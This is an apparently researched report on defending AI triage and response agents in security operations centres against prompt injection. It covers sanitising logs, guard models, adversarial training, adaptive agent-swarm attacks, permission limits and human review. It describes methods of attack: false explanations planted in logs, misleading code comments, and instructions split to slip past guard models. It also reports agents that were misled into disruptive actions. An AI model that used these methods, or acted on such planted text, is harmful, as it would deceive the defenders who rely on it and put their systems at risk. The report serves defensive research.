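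All four models date from late 2025, and their successors may be more restrained. Opus 4.6, a newer model, still issued dangerous commands on 18% of LogJack's harmless logs, though that test involved repairing cloud systems, not containing an intruder.

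## Filtering and separating untrusted text

Planted text can steer a triage model or a response agent only if it reaches the model and the model gives it weight. A defender can remove the text, replace it with a label, mark it as data, screen it with a guard model, or train the main model to resist it.

### Replacing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield alongside their attack tool, AIOpsDoom. It substitutes neutral labels for any text in raw telemetry that an outsider could have written, and passes the records on otherwise unchanged. The method relies on the fixed structure of telemetry. An application writes a message such as "user X is not registered" from a template in which only X changes, so software can learn in advance which part of each record an outsider controls.

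This learning happens before the agent goes into service. AIOpsShield uses AIOpsDoom's crawler and request generator to send the application requests that carry a unique harmless string in place of the payload. It then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for that string. Outsiders can write to any field that contains it. A language model then writes a pattern that splits each affected record into named parts, such as the time, the error code and the username. The software tests the pattern on five copies of the record filled with random characters, and makes the model try again if the pattern fails.

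Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks every record the agent requests against these patterns and replaces the untrusted parts with labels, so a username might become "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that one unknown username appears in 40 failed logins. The original records stay in the store for human analysts.

The setup produced 84 patterns for the demonstration social network, 132 for the online shop and 12 for the hotel site. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attacks that had succeeded 90% of the time, none worked. This test favours the defence, because the same request generator found the fields to protect and then planted the payloads, so the test couldn't have revealed a field that the generator misses. Pasquini and colleagues reply that a defender, who has the source code, should be able to find more entry points than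 an attacker can. They advise checking the patterns by hand and acknowledge that the method may fail on records with no regular structure. A new version of the application could also add messages that no pattern covers, so the defender would probably have to repeat the setup after updates.

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether AIOpsShield makes an agent worse at its normal work by giving the agent 12 fault-finding and repair tasks, three times each, with no attack. It solved 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without. However, the test had little chance of detecting a loss in performance. The agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, and all 12 involved either a wrongly configured port or an unregistered database user, which text typed by visitors would not help to explain.

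### When the removed text is the evidence

AIOpsShield assumes that text from users contributes little to an investigation. This is often true of IT faults, but not of attacks. If it processed the shop's log line, it would replace both the false clearance in the user agent and the SQL fragment in the search field with labels. The model would receive only the address that requested the search page, the time and the response. This would stop the false clearance from misleading the model, but it would also remove the evidence of the attempted break-in.

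How much the model loses depends on the attack. Password guessing shows up as a large number of failed logins, which the model can still see after the replacement. SQL injection, phishing emails and malicious scripts are recognisable mainly by their content, which the replacement removes. Injection payloads are also evidence of an attack. Pasquini and colleagues' unprotected agent often recognised standard injection phrases as an attack, but with AIOpsShield in place it would never have seen them.

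One compromise would be to run conventional detection rules on the original text first and put the result in the label, for example "search term, matches SQL injection rule". This would give the model a finding that the attacker can't dispute, but no information about attacks the rules don't cover. Pasquini and colleagues didn't test this. Pandey and Bhujang's filter, which replaces only phrases that look like injections, loses less evidence but leaves most false explanations in place.

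### Cleaning up code

An attacker controls every part of a script they submit, so a scanner can't separate trusted fields from untrusted ones. The scanner can still remove parts that influence the model without affecting what the program does. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), a report on its tests with reassuring comments and oversized scripts, recommends five steps.

| Step | Purpose | What Cloudflare measured |
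|---|---|---|
| Remove comments | Takes out reassuring notes | Detection with and without added comments |
| Put functional code first when cutting a long script | Keeps boilerplate and libraries from filling the context window | Detection by file size, but not the effect of reordering |
| Give variables neutral names | Stops friendly names from influencing the model | Nothing |
| Ask specific questions, such as "Is this phishing?" | Replaces a vague question about abuse | Nothing |
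| Compare claims of safety with what the code does | Catches false claims without penalising honest documentation | Nothing |

Even the evidence for removing comments is indirect, because Cloudflare added comments to scripts and never tested removing them. Its results suggest that removal would help one cheaper model on scripts with 20 added comments, but would hurt another on scripts with 1,000, where the many reassuring comments had raised its detection rate. A scanner could avoid this loss by recording suspicious comments before deleting them.

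The case for removing comments is stronger when an attacker has tailored them to a particular piece of code. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tailored comments reversed more than 90% of correct findings, and deleting comments before the scan would have removed them. But an attacker can instead put the message in a string that the program never uses or in the pull request description, and deleting comments removes neither.

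Putting functional code first addresses the larger problem, since the models caught only about 15% of scripts over 3 MB. But the scanner has to identify the boilerplate, and an attacker could hide malicious lines in a copied library to have them cut. It would be safer to discard a library only if it exactly matches the published version.

Replacing variable names with neutral ones also removes accurate clues about what the code does. Each specific question takes one model call, and the questions can miss kinds of abuse that nobody thought to ask about. Asking only about phishing and proxies would have missed 13 of Cloudflare's 100 scripts.

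### Marking the data and screening it

Marking keeps all the evidence because the software passes on the full text. The software either surrounds the text with special markers (spotlighting) or repeats the operator's task after it (sandwiching). Both methods are meant to help the model distinguish instructions from data.

A guard model scores how closely the text resembles an injection, and the software uses that score to decide whether to let the text through. Most guard models can read only a short passage at a time. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 as 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. One log line usually fits, but a script or a batch of alerts does not.

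Software either cuts off longer inputs, so the guard never sees the rest, or splits them into segments, scores each one separately and typically acts on the highest score. Zhou and colleagues showed that an instruction spread thinly across many segments can pass, because no single segment looks suspicious but the main model reads them all together. Splitting also makes false alarms more likely. A prompt of 128,000 tokens contains 250 segments of 512 tokens. If the guard wrongly flagged one harmless segment in 1,000, with independent errors, it would flag 22% of harmless prompts of that length.

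*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared marking with guard models on the small model Qwen3-4B, using five kinds of ready-made attack on an agent doing everyday tasks such as banking and travel booking.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks finished under attack | User's tasks finished with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
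| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| DataSentinel (guard) | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| PromptGuard (guard) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (guard) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |

Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of attacks that imitated the model's own chat markers, from 46.2% to 45.7%. The guard models stopped more attacks, but the agent finished fewer tasks because the software threw away the whole email or document the guard flagged.

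If a SOC discarded flagged text, an attacker could put an obvious injection phrase in every malicious request so that the guard would remove those requests from the analysis. Sending flagged records to an analyst is more useful, although an attacker could then put the same phrase in harmless requests to create extra work.

Guard models also caught few or none of the AIOpsDoom payloads. Pasquini and colleagues tested Microsoft's commercial PromptShields, the largest version of Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, and DataSentinel, a research system that uses a language model trained to spot injections. The first two caught none, and DataSentinel caught 15%. The researchers screened the agent's input one line at a time, so short context windows did not cause the failures. The payloads were false explanations of a fault, so they lacked the commands that these detectors look for.

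None of the three detectors raised a false alarm, but PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 flagged nothing, so their lack of false alarms is not very informative. Training a guard to recognise false explanations would probably cause false alarms, because genuine log messages sometimes recommend a fix too.

### Training the model to resist

Training changes how the main model responds to the evidence but leaves the evidence itself unchanged. In a common method, an attacking model tries to hijack the main model and receives a reward each time it succeeds. The developer collects the successful attacks and trains the main model to finish the user's task despite them. A larger collection should produce a more resistant model.

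He and colleagues tested this assumption with two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. PISmith collected more working attacks than RL-Hammer on both target models, with 7,132 compared with 4,282 on Qwen3-4B and 1,783 compared with 1,671 on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each target on each collection in two ways. Supervised training taught it to copy correct actions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. They then attacked the trained models with three unfamiliar methods on 40 test cases. The table shows the success rate of the most successful method, and its last column covers PIPETTE, their own attack tool.

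| Target and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four settings. But each case counts for 2.5 points, so two of those three differences are only one or two cases. Only the gap on Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning is large, at 19 cases against 11, and even that could just about be chance. The results support the claim that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but they are weaker evidence that more attacks make a defence worse.

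He and colleagues think the older tools kept producing variations of the same attacks. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns rewards by rewording that trick. The researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies, and measured how well these accounted for a separate set of attacks. For both older tools, this coverage stopped improving early in the run. PIPETTE therefore gives its attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy it hasn't found before. Its attacks produced the most resistant model in all four settings, but its collections of attacks were also the largest, so variety may not be the only reason.

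PIPETTE's full method also trains the target model to check, before each action, whether the data it has just received contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's task. With the full method, the ready-made attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times per case succeeded in up to 10% of cases, depending on the model.

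| Model | Before training | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The 40 cases were hard ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that He and colleagues chose them because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. However, the attacker was a small model, and He and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget might get through more often.

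Training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Supervised training on the older tools' attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B finished from 40% to about 16%, perhaps because it learned to give up when data looked suspicious. A triage model that did this would be useless, because its job is to read suspicious data. PIPETTE avoided this drop by also scoring individual words of the model's output, and the trained Llama finished 41%.

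Such training may not help much against false explanations. PIPETTE's second check tests whether an action serves the user's task. A log entry that blames an outdated server and recommends an upgrade passes this check, because the operator asked for a cause and a remedy. So does a claim that a break-in was an approved exercise, because the model's task includes deciding whether activity is approved. He and colleagues tested attacks that redirect an agent to a different task, not attacks that mislead it within its assigned task.

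### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because it was tested against fixed attacks. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PIArena* that many defences first reported as effective later proved much less robust. For example, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested spotlighting and sandwiching on the everyday tasks He and colleagues used. Ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that revised its text after each failure succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

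Both models and attackers have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind report, found that attacks from a public hacking contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents share notes, compare their best attempts and have up to 320 tries between them at each of 100 scenarios.

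In each scenario, the target model uses tools for a user, and the attacker controls part of one tool's reply. The attack succeeds if the target then makes a particular unrelated tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The researchers chose harmless calls so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising a dangerous action. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each target resisted when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, ran the agents.

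| Target | Resisted 150 tries | Resisted all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

The attacker's ability mattered as much as the target's. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 tries when Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attacking agents, but attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios when a copy of Argon ran them. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted call look like a necessary step in the user's task. False explanations worked against repair agents for the same reason.

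These figures probably exaggerate the danger to a SOC, because the researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external safety filters and the attacker saw the target's response to every attempt. The shop's visitor never sees the triage model's answer, but could still practise on the same model through an ordinary account before sending the request.

The results for the last three models in the table also suggest a risk in Hugging Face's remedy for refusals, which was to switch to GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 resists injection as poorly as its successor, GLM-5.3, a defender who makes the same switch would avoid the refusals but use a model that is much easier to mislead.

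### The rates that developers report

Developers now publish prompt injection success rates when they release models. Anthropic reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures an attacker's chance of succeeding within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 results, and The Decoder adds the figure for Fable 5.

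| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

In September Anthropic described the newer Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

Attacks are much more likely to succeed when attackers can try many times. A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 3.0% of the time, which is not far above the 2.0% that Anthropic measured. The same calculation gives 18% for 100 attempts, which is probably too high because real attempts are not independent. For the older Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates of 4.7% after one attempt,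 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would have reached 99% after 100.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. According to The Decoder, no attack on the later Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. A low attack success rate in one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, and log triage differs from all of these settings.

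A security team could measure its exposure using old alerts whose outcomes it knows. It would add false explanations to the fields an outsider can write, run each alert through its triage tool with and without them, and count the verdicts that change. Repeating the test with wording revised after each failure would show how much an attacker could gain from practice. The team could then repeat both tests with its filters on, including unaltered attacks to see how many the filters hide from the model.

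## Limiting the damage when the model is misled

Filters and training make injections succeed less often, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded against the most resistant model in Google DeepMind's tests in 34 of 100 scenarios. Defenders therefore have to plan for injections that succeed. Even when planted text changes what the model writes, the surrounding software still enforces its permissions, and a detector that never reads the text is unaffected.

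### Read-only access

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with tight limits of this kind. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for 14 months and built a "Companion" that investigates alerts and drafts reports. Its model can only call functions from a fixed list, such as retrieving a ticket or searching the logs. Software checks the arguments of every call, and none of the functions can change anything in the SOC's systems. If planted text misleads the Companion, it wastes an investigation or writes a false report, but it can't take an account or machine offline.

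Read-only access does not stop data from leaking. The Companion can search the web and query outside reputation services, so planted text might get it to put a secret from a log into a query. Banstola and colleagues don't report testing this. A stricter design would have software copy the search term from a fixed field of the alert, so that the model couldn't write its own.

*'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), an article from the security advisory firm IANS, recommends limiting all agents that read logs to read-only access, with no access to DNS, identity systems or production. It also recommends giving each agent its own account. If an agent uses an employee's credentials, no one can tell from the logs whether the person or the agent made a change.

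Even if one agent reads and another acts, the first agent's report can carry the payload to the second. Sentry's agent Seer passed on an attacker's fix in this way. The acting agent is safer if it receives only fixed fields, such as a machine's identifier and one of a few permitted actions, with no free text.

### A guarantee for the most critical machines

Even a short list of permitted actions is dangerous if a misled agent can choose any target. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, workshop at the NDSS security conference, February 2026) proves that a response system can be built so that one manipulated log entry cannot make it disrupt the organisation's most critical machines.

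The system, Agent-Lock, does not trust the model to act on its own. The model can only propose an action, in a fixed format that gives the type of action, the target and the supporting evidence. Ordinary software then allows the proposal, blocks it or sends it to a person. To decide, it looks up the target in the organisation's inventory, which sorts machines into tiers. The top tier includes domain controllers, the servers that check employees' logins. The software always blocks disruptive actions against top-tier machines. Since only allowed actions reach the systems, no log entry can cause such an action.

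The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The inventory labels every top-tier machine correctly. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the inventory as top-tier.
- An allowed action does exactly what its description states, with no side effects.
- The attacker manipulates at most one log record per decision and cannot alter the inventory or Agent-Lock itself.

The proof depends much more on the inventory than on the limit of one log record, because the rule never uses the logs. Agent-Lock updates its copy of the inventory hourly and may keep individual entries for another hour, so a server that has just become critical could go unprotected for a while.

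The guarantee covers only the top tier, so an agent could still disable every account in the shop's warehouse if other rules allowed it. The guarantee also covers only actions the operator has classed as disruptive. Addington's examples are isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing access rules. Blocking an address is not among them, although that is how the agent in Nguyen's test caused an outage. The paper's sample code checks only for isolation and shutdown. Agent-Lock has a separate rule against cutting off monitoring and login systems, but the experiments did not test it.

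The rule also protects intruders in some cases. If an attacker takes over a domain controller, the agent can't isolate it. It also can't isolate an attacker's own laptop on the network, because a machine missing from the inventory counts as top-tier. A person has to act in both cases. The proof doesn't cover an agent that wrongly closes an alert and does nothing.

Addington tested the system with GPT-4 on 50 synthetic incidents, five times each. With Agent-Lock, the agent handled 94% of real threats correctly, down from 98% without it. Harmful or incorrect actions fell from 14% to zero on harmless anomalies, and from 22% to zero on logs with injections or false evidence against internal machines.

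Most of the protection against injection came from a rule that high-impact actions need evidence from a trusted source, and a user agent doesn't count as one. Eight of ten injections succeeded without this rule, and none did with it. That 80% success rate is hard to reconcile with the 22% for the agent with no safeguards, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The rule as printed also takes the source's name from the agent's own proposal, so a hijacked agent could name a trusted source. To prevent this, the software would have to check the cited record itself.

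### Missing answers and second opinions

Limits on a model's actions don't help when it is misled into clearing a malicious file or closing a real alert. ESET advises that no model should have sole authority to declare code safe.

A scanner should also clear an item only if the model received all the evidence and returned a complete verdict. Refusals, timeouts, malformed replies, truncated files and empty sandbox reports would all count as no verdict. The Companion applies part of this rule by ending runs that exceed their time limit and marking them as failed. Under the rule, the share of unanswered files that pass is zero in the miss-rate formula for planted refusals.

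An attacker can deliberately fill the queue of held alerts, so automated checks such as signature matching, a sandbox or a model from another provider should run first, leaving analysts only the alerts these checks can't resolve. Held alerts also need a deadline after which someone must review them.

A second detector helps most when its errors differ from the model's. *Trusting the Tool* found that models auditing code defer to claims from program-analysis tools, so a model that sees another detector's verdict may easily repeat it. Correct notes from these tools raised accuracy by only 0.02, which is within the margin of error. Telling models to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 0.18 in the main experiment, but the gain did not hold up on new data. A second model should therefore judge the item before it sees the first verdict. Even then, the same false explanation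 may mislead both models, so a conventional rule or a sandbox is usually a more independent check.

### Approval by someone who reads the AI's report

Human approval is the standard safeguard for whatever remains. IANS recommends it for high-impact changes, such as those to DNS and certificates. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. Addington objects that reviewing every decision loses the speed that justifies using an agent, and would require human review only for ambiguous or high-impact actions.

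Human approval protects only to the extent that the approver checks something other than the model's own account. People tend to rely too much on automated systems, which researchers call automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people both act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. An attacker who gets the model to leave a break-in out of its summary exploits the second tendency.

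Security staff expect to rely too much on models. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. In almost every interview, over-reliance received the highest rating of the five risks discussed, and a few practitioners admitted that they don't always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience, and explanations that sound coherent even when wrong. One SOC manager described how trust builds up until "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?"

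Few experiments have tested analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls studies of how confidence scores and similar signals affect escalation "scant". Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model took less effort and were more consistent.

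The most detailed evidence of what analysts do with AI reports comes from the Companion, which six experienced analysts used on 108 tickets over three months. Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed.

| Companion's draft verdict | Tickets | Analyst's final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 benign |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 benign, 12 uncertain, 2 malicious |
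| Malicious | 30 | 22 malicious, 1 uncertain, 7 benign |

The figures in the benign row and the split in the malicious row follow from the published totals. Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 91% of tickets, and half of the final reports matched the draft by at least 96.7%. However, analysts kept the draft's verdict in only 67% of tickets. Banstola and colleagues take this, and one case where an analyst caught an invented domain name, as a sign that the analysts remained vigilant.

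But when analysts disagreed with the Companion, they nearly always made the verdict less alarming. No analyst overturned a benign verdict, and analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty from 26 reports. This suggests that an attacker who could get the Companion to draft a "benign" verdict would face little resistance. The evidence is limited, since the 38 benign drafts may all have been correct, nobody checked the verdicts independently, and the analysts chose which tickets to use the Companion on. The study also did not test planted text.

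Analysts rarely used the Companion until the software began attaching screenshots of the pages behind each lookup, which made its work easier to check. The model can't forge these screenshots, and a screenshot of a log line would show an analyst any payload in it. However, the screenshots cover only the lookups the model makes, so a misled model could skip one that mattered.

### Why most alarms are false

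Approval also depends on how many requests reach the approver, and in security most of them are false alarms. Axelsson explained why in 2000 with Bayes' theorem. If b is the share of events that are malicious, t the share of malicious events that raise an alarm, and a the share of harmless events that do, then:

share of alarms that are real = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·a)

Suppose one event in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 90% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million events, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of about 1,090 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

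Axelsson's own, harsher example, reproduced in Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012), assumes a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even if the system detected every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that only about 2% of alarms were real. The rate would have to fall to 0.001% for 66% of alarms to be real.

The same formula gives the drawback of adding a second detector. In the table, each detector has the 90% and 0.1% rates from the first example, and their errors are independent.

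| Setup | Malicious events caught | Alarms per million events | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1,090 | 8% |
| One detector with perfect detection | 100% | 1,100 | 9% |
| One detector with a tenth of the false alarms | 90% | 190 | 47% |
| Two detectors, either can raise an alarm | 99% | 2,098 | 5% |
| Two detectors, both must agree | 81% | 82 | 99% |

Requiring two detectors to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but an attacker then needs to fool only one of them. Letting either detector raise an alarm forces the attacker to fool both, but doubles the number of alarms. Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That makes sense for a single alert, but it gives those people more alerts to read.

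People also perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common, according to *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on analysts. It notes that intrusion detectors often have false-alarm rates above 95%.

### Floods that hide a real attack

Suppose the shop's analysts receive 1,000 alerts a day in random order and can review 200. They then have a 20% chance of reading any particular real alert. If an attacker triggers another 1,000 alerts with harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the chance falls to 10%. An attack that raises several alerts is easier to catch. If it raises five of the original 1,000, analysts have about a 67% chance of reading at least one.

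If analysts tried to read everything, each alert would get a fifth of the time. The fastest of the Companion's regular users closed a ticket in a median of 7.6 minutes. At that speed, 200 alerts would take about 25 hours of work, and 1,000 would take about 127. An attacker can create the same pressure by provoking hundreds of approval requests from an agent, so that the approver must either delay the genuine ones or approve them all without checking.

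The outcome also depends on what happens to the alerts nobody reads. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks. As the share of alerts they can review rises from 12% to 100%, the share of harmless events that lead to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls from 97.1% to 88.5% because the analysts dismiss some real attacks. The figures fit a system that acts on every alert the analysts don't reach. In a SOC where unread alerts expire, the same assumptions would give a detection rate of about 11% at the lowest capacity.

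Huang and Zhu (2021) named deliberate flooding "informational denial-of-service" (IDoS) in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*. An IDoS attack exhausts the attention of the people who watch alerts, much as an ordinary denial-of-service attack exhausts a computer with requests. Their later paper, *RADAMS* (2021), gives the example of an attacker who repeatedly tries wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor.

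Huang and Zhu propose making some alerts less noticeable, so that an operator can finish examining one before the next interrupts. In their simulations, risk was lowest at a moderate level of deliberate inattention, and a system that learned which alerts to play down cut risk by up to 20%. The operators were mathematical models, so this is not evidence about real analysts. Huang and Zhu also found that the most destructive floods took too many resources to be worthwhile for the attacker. That may not deter the shop's visitor, who can raise alerts with web requests that take almost no resources.

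A simpler defence is to group similar alerts. If 800 of the 1,000 alerts are failed logins from one address, software can show them as a single item. Attackers can respond by varying their decoys, or by making the real attack resemble the decoys so that it is grouped with them. They can also hide among alerts that analysts are used to dismissing. At the university, 15 of the uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign came from a single rule about a tunnelling service that students often use, and an intruder using the same service would have looked like a student.

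Ranking alerts by priority lets analysts read the worst first, but if the order is fixed, an attacker can learn which kinds of alert nobody reaches. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) treated the choice of which alerts to investigate as a game against an attacker who knows the defender's policy and every alert the defender has already investigated. They repeatedly trained the two sides against each other, which produced a partly random defence policy, so the attacker can't fully predict which alerts will be investigated.

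They tested it with Suricata, a free intrusion detector, on recorded traffic scaled up to about 92,000 false alerts per half hour. In the main comparison, the defender could investigate 1,000 of them. Its losses were about 50% lower than when it spread investigations evenly across alert types, and the even spread did much better than Suricata's built-in priorities. Misjudging the attacker's resources worsened the result by only about 5%.

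The test counted an attack as stopped whenever its alerts were investigated in time, and it left out one attack that raised no alerts. The attacker in the test hid among ordinary false alarms and added no decoys. Tong and colleagues present the method as an addition to grouping, because grouping aggressively enough to clear the queue would discard real attacks.

### Does AI triage relieve the queue?

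AI triage can greatly shorten the queue. The redesigned system that Tsegai and colleagues tested escalated 18.4% of alerts and missed 3.1% of those from the attack. At those rates, it would send analysts 184 of the shop's 1,000 alerts. They could read all 184 in full, so a real alert would reach a person about 97% of the time instead of 20%. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers tuned the design on the same alerts they used to test it.

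An attacker would then try to make the model close the real alert. If planted text succeeds with probability x, the chance that a person reads the alert is 0.97 × (1 − x), which falls below the original 20% only when x exceeds about 79%. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, the most effective payload got 68% of malicious records labelled benign with no defence and 15% with structured prompting. On those figures, even a poorly protected triage model would do better than a random queue, though a tailored attack like the ones on code reviewers could reverse that result.

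Flooding still works to some extent. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* found that models flag a lot of harmless activity and react strongly to unusual names and high volumes, both of which an attacker can produce. If the attacker adds 1,000 decoys and the model escalates 30% of them, analysts face 484 alerts in total and read 41% of them, so the real one has about a 40% chance of being read. Without AI triage, the same flood would cut that chance to 10%.

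The weak point moves from alerts that analysts have no time to read to alerts that the model has closed. These are harder to notice because a closed alert looks finished. In the example without a flood, analysts have time for 16 more reviews each day after the 184 escalated alerts. If they use these to check a random sample of the 816 closed alerts, and an intruder causes one wrongly closed alert a day, they have a 45% chance of reading at least one of the intruder's alerts within 30 days. The SOC could also use the sample to make its own estimate of how often the model wrongly closes alerts, provided reviewers read the original records before the model's explanation.
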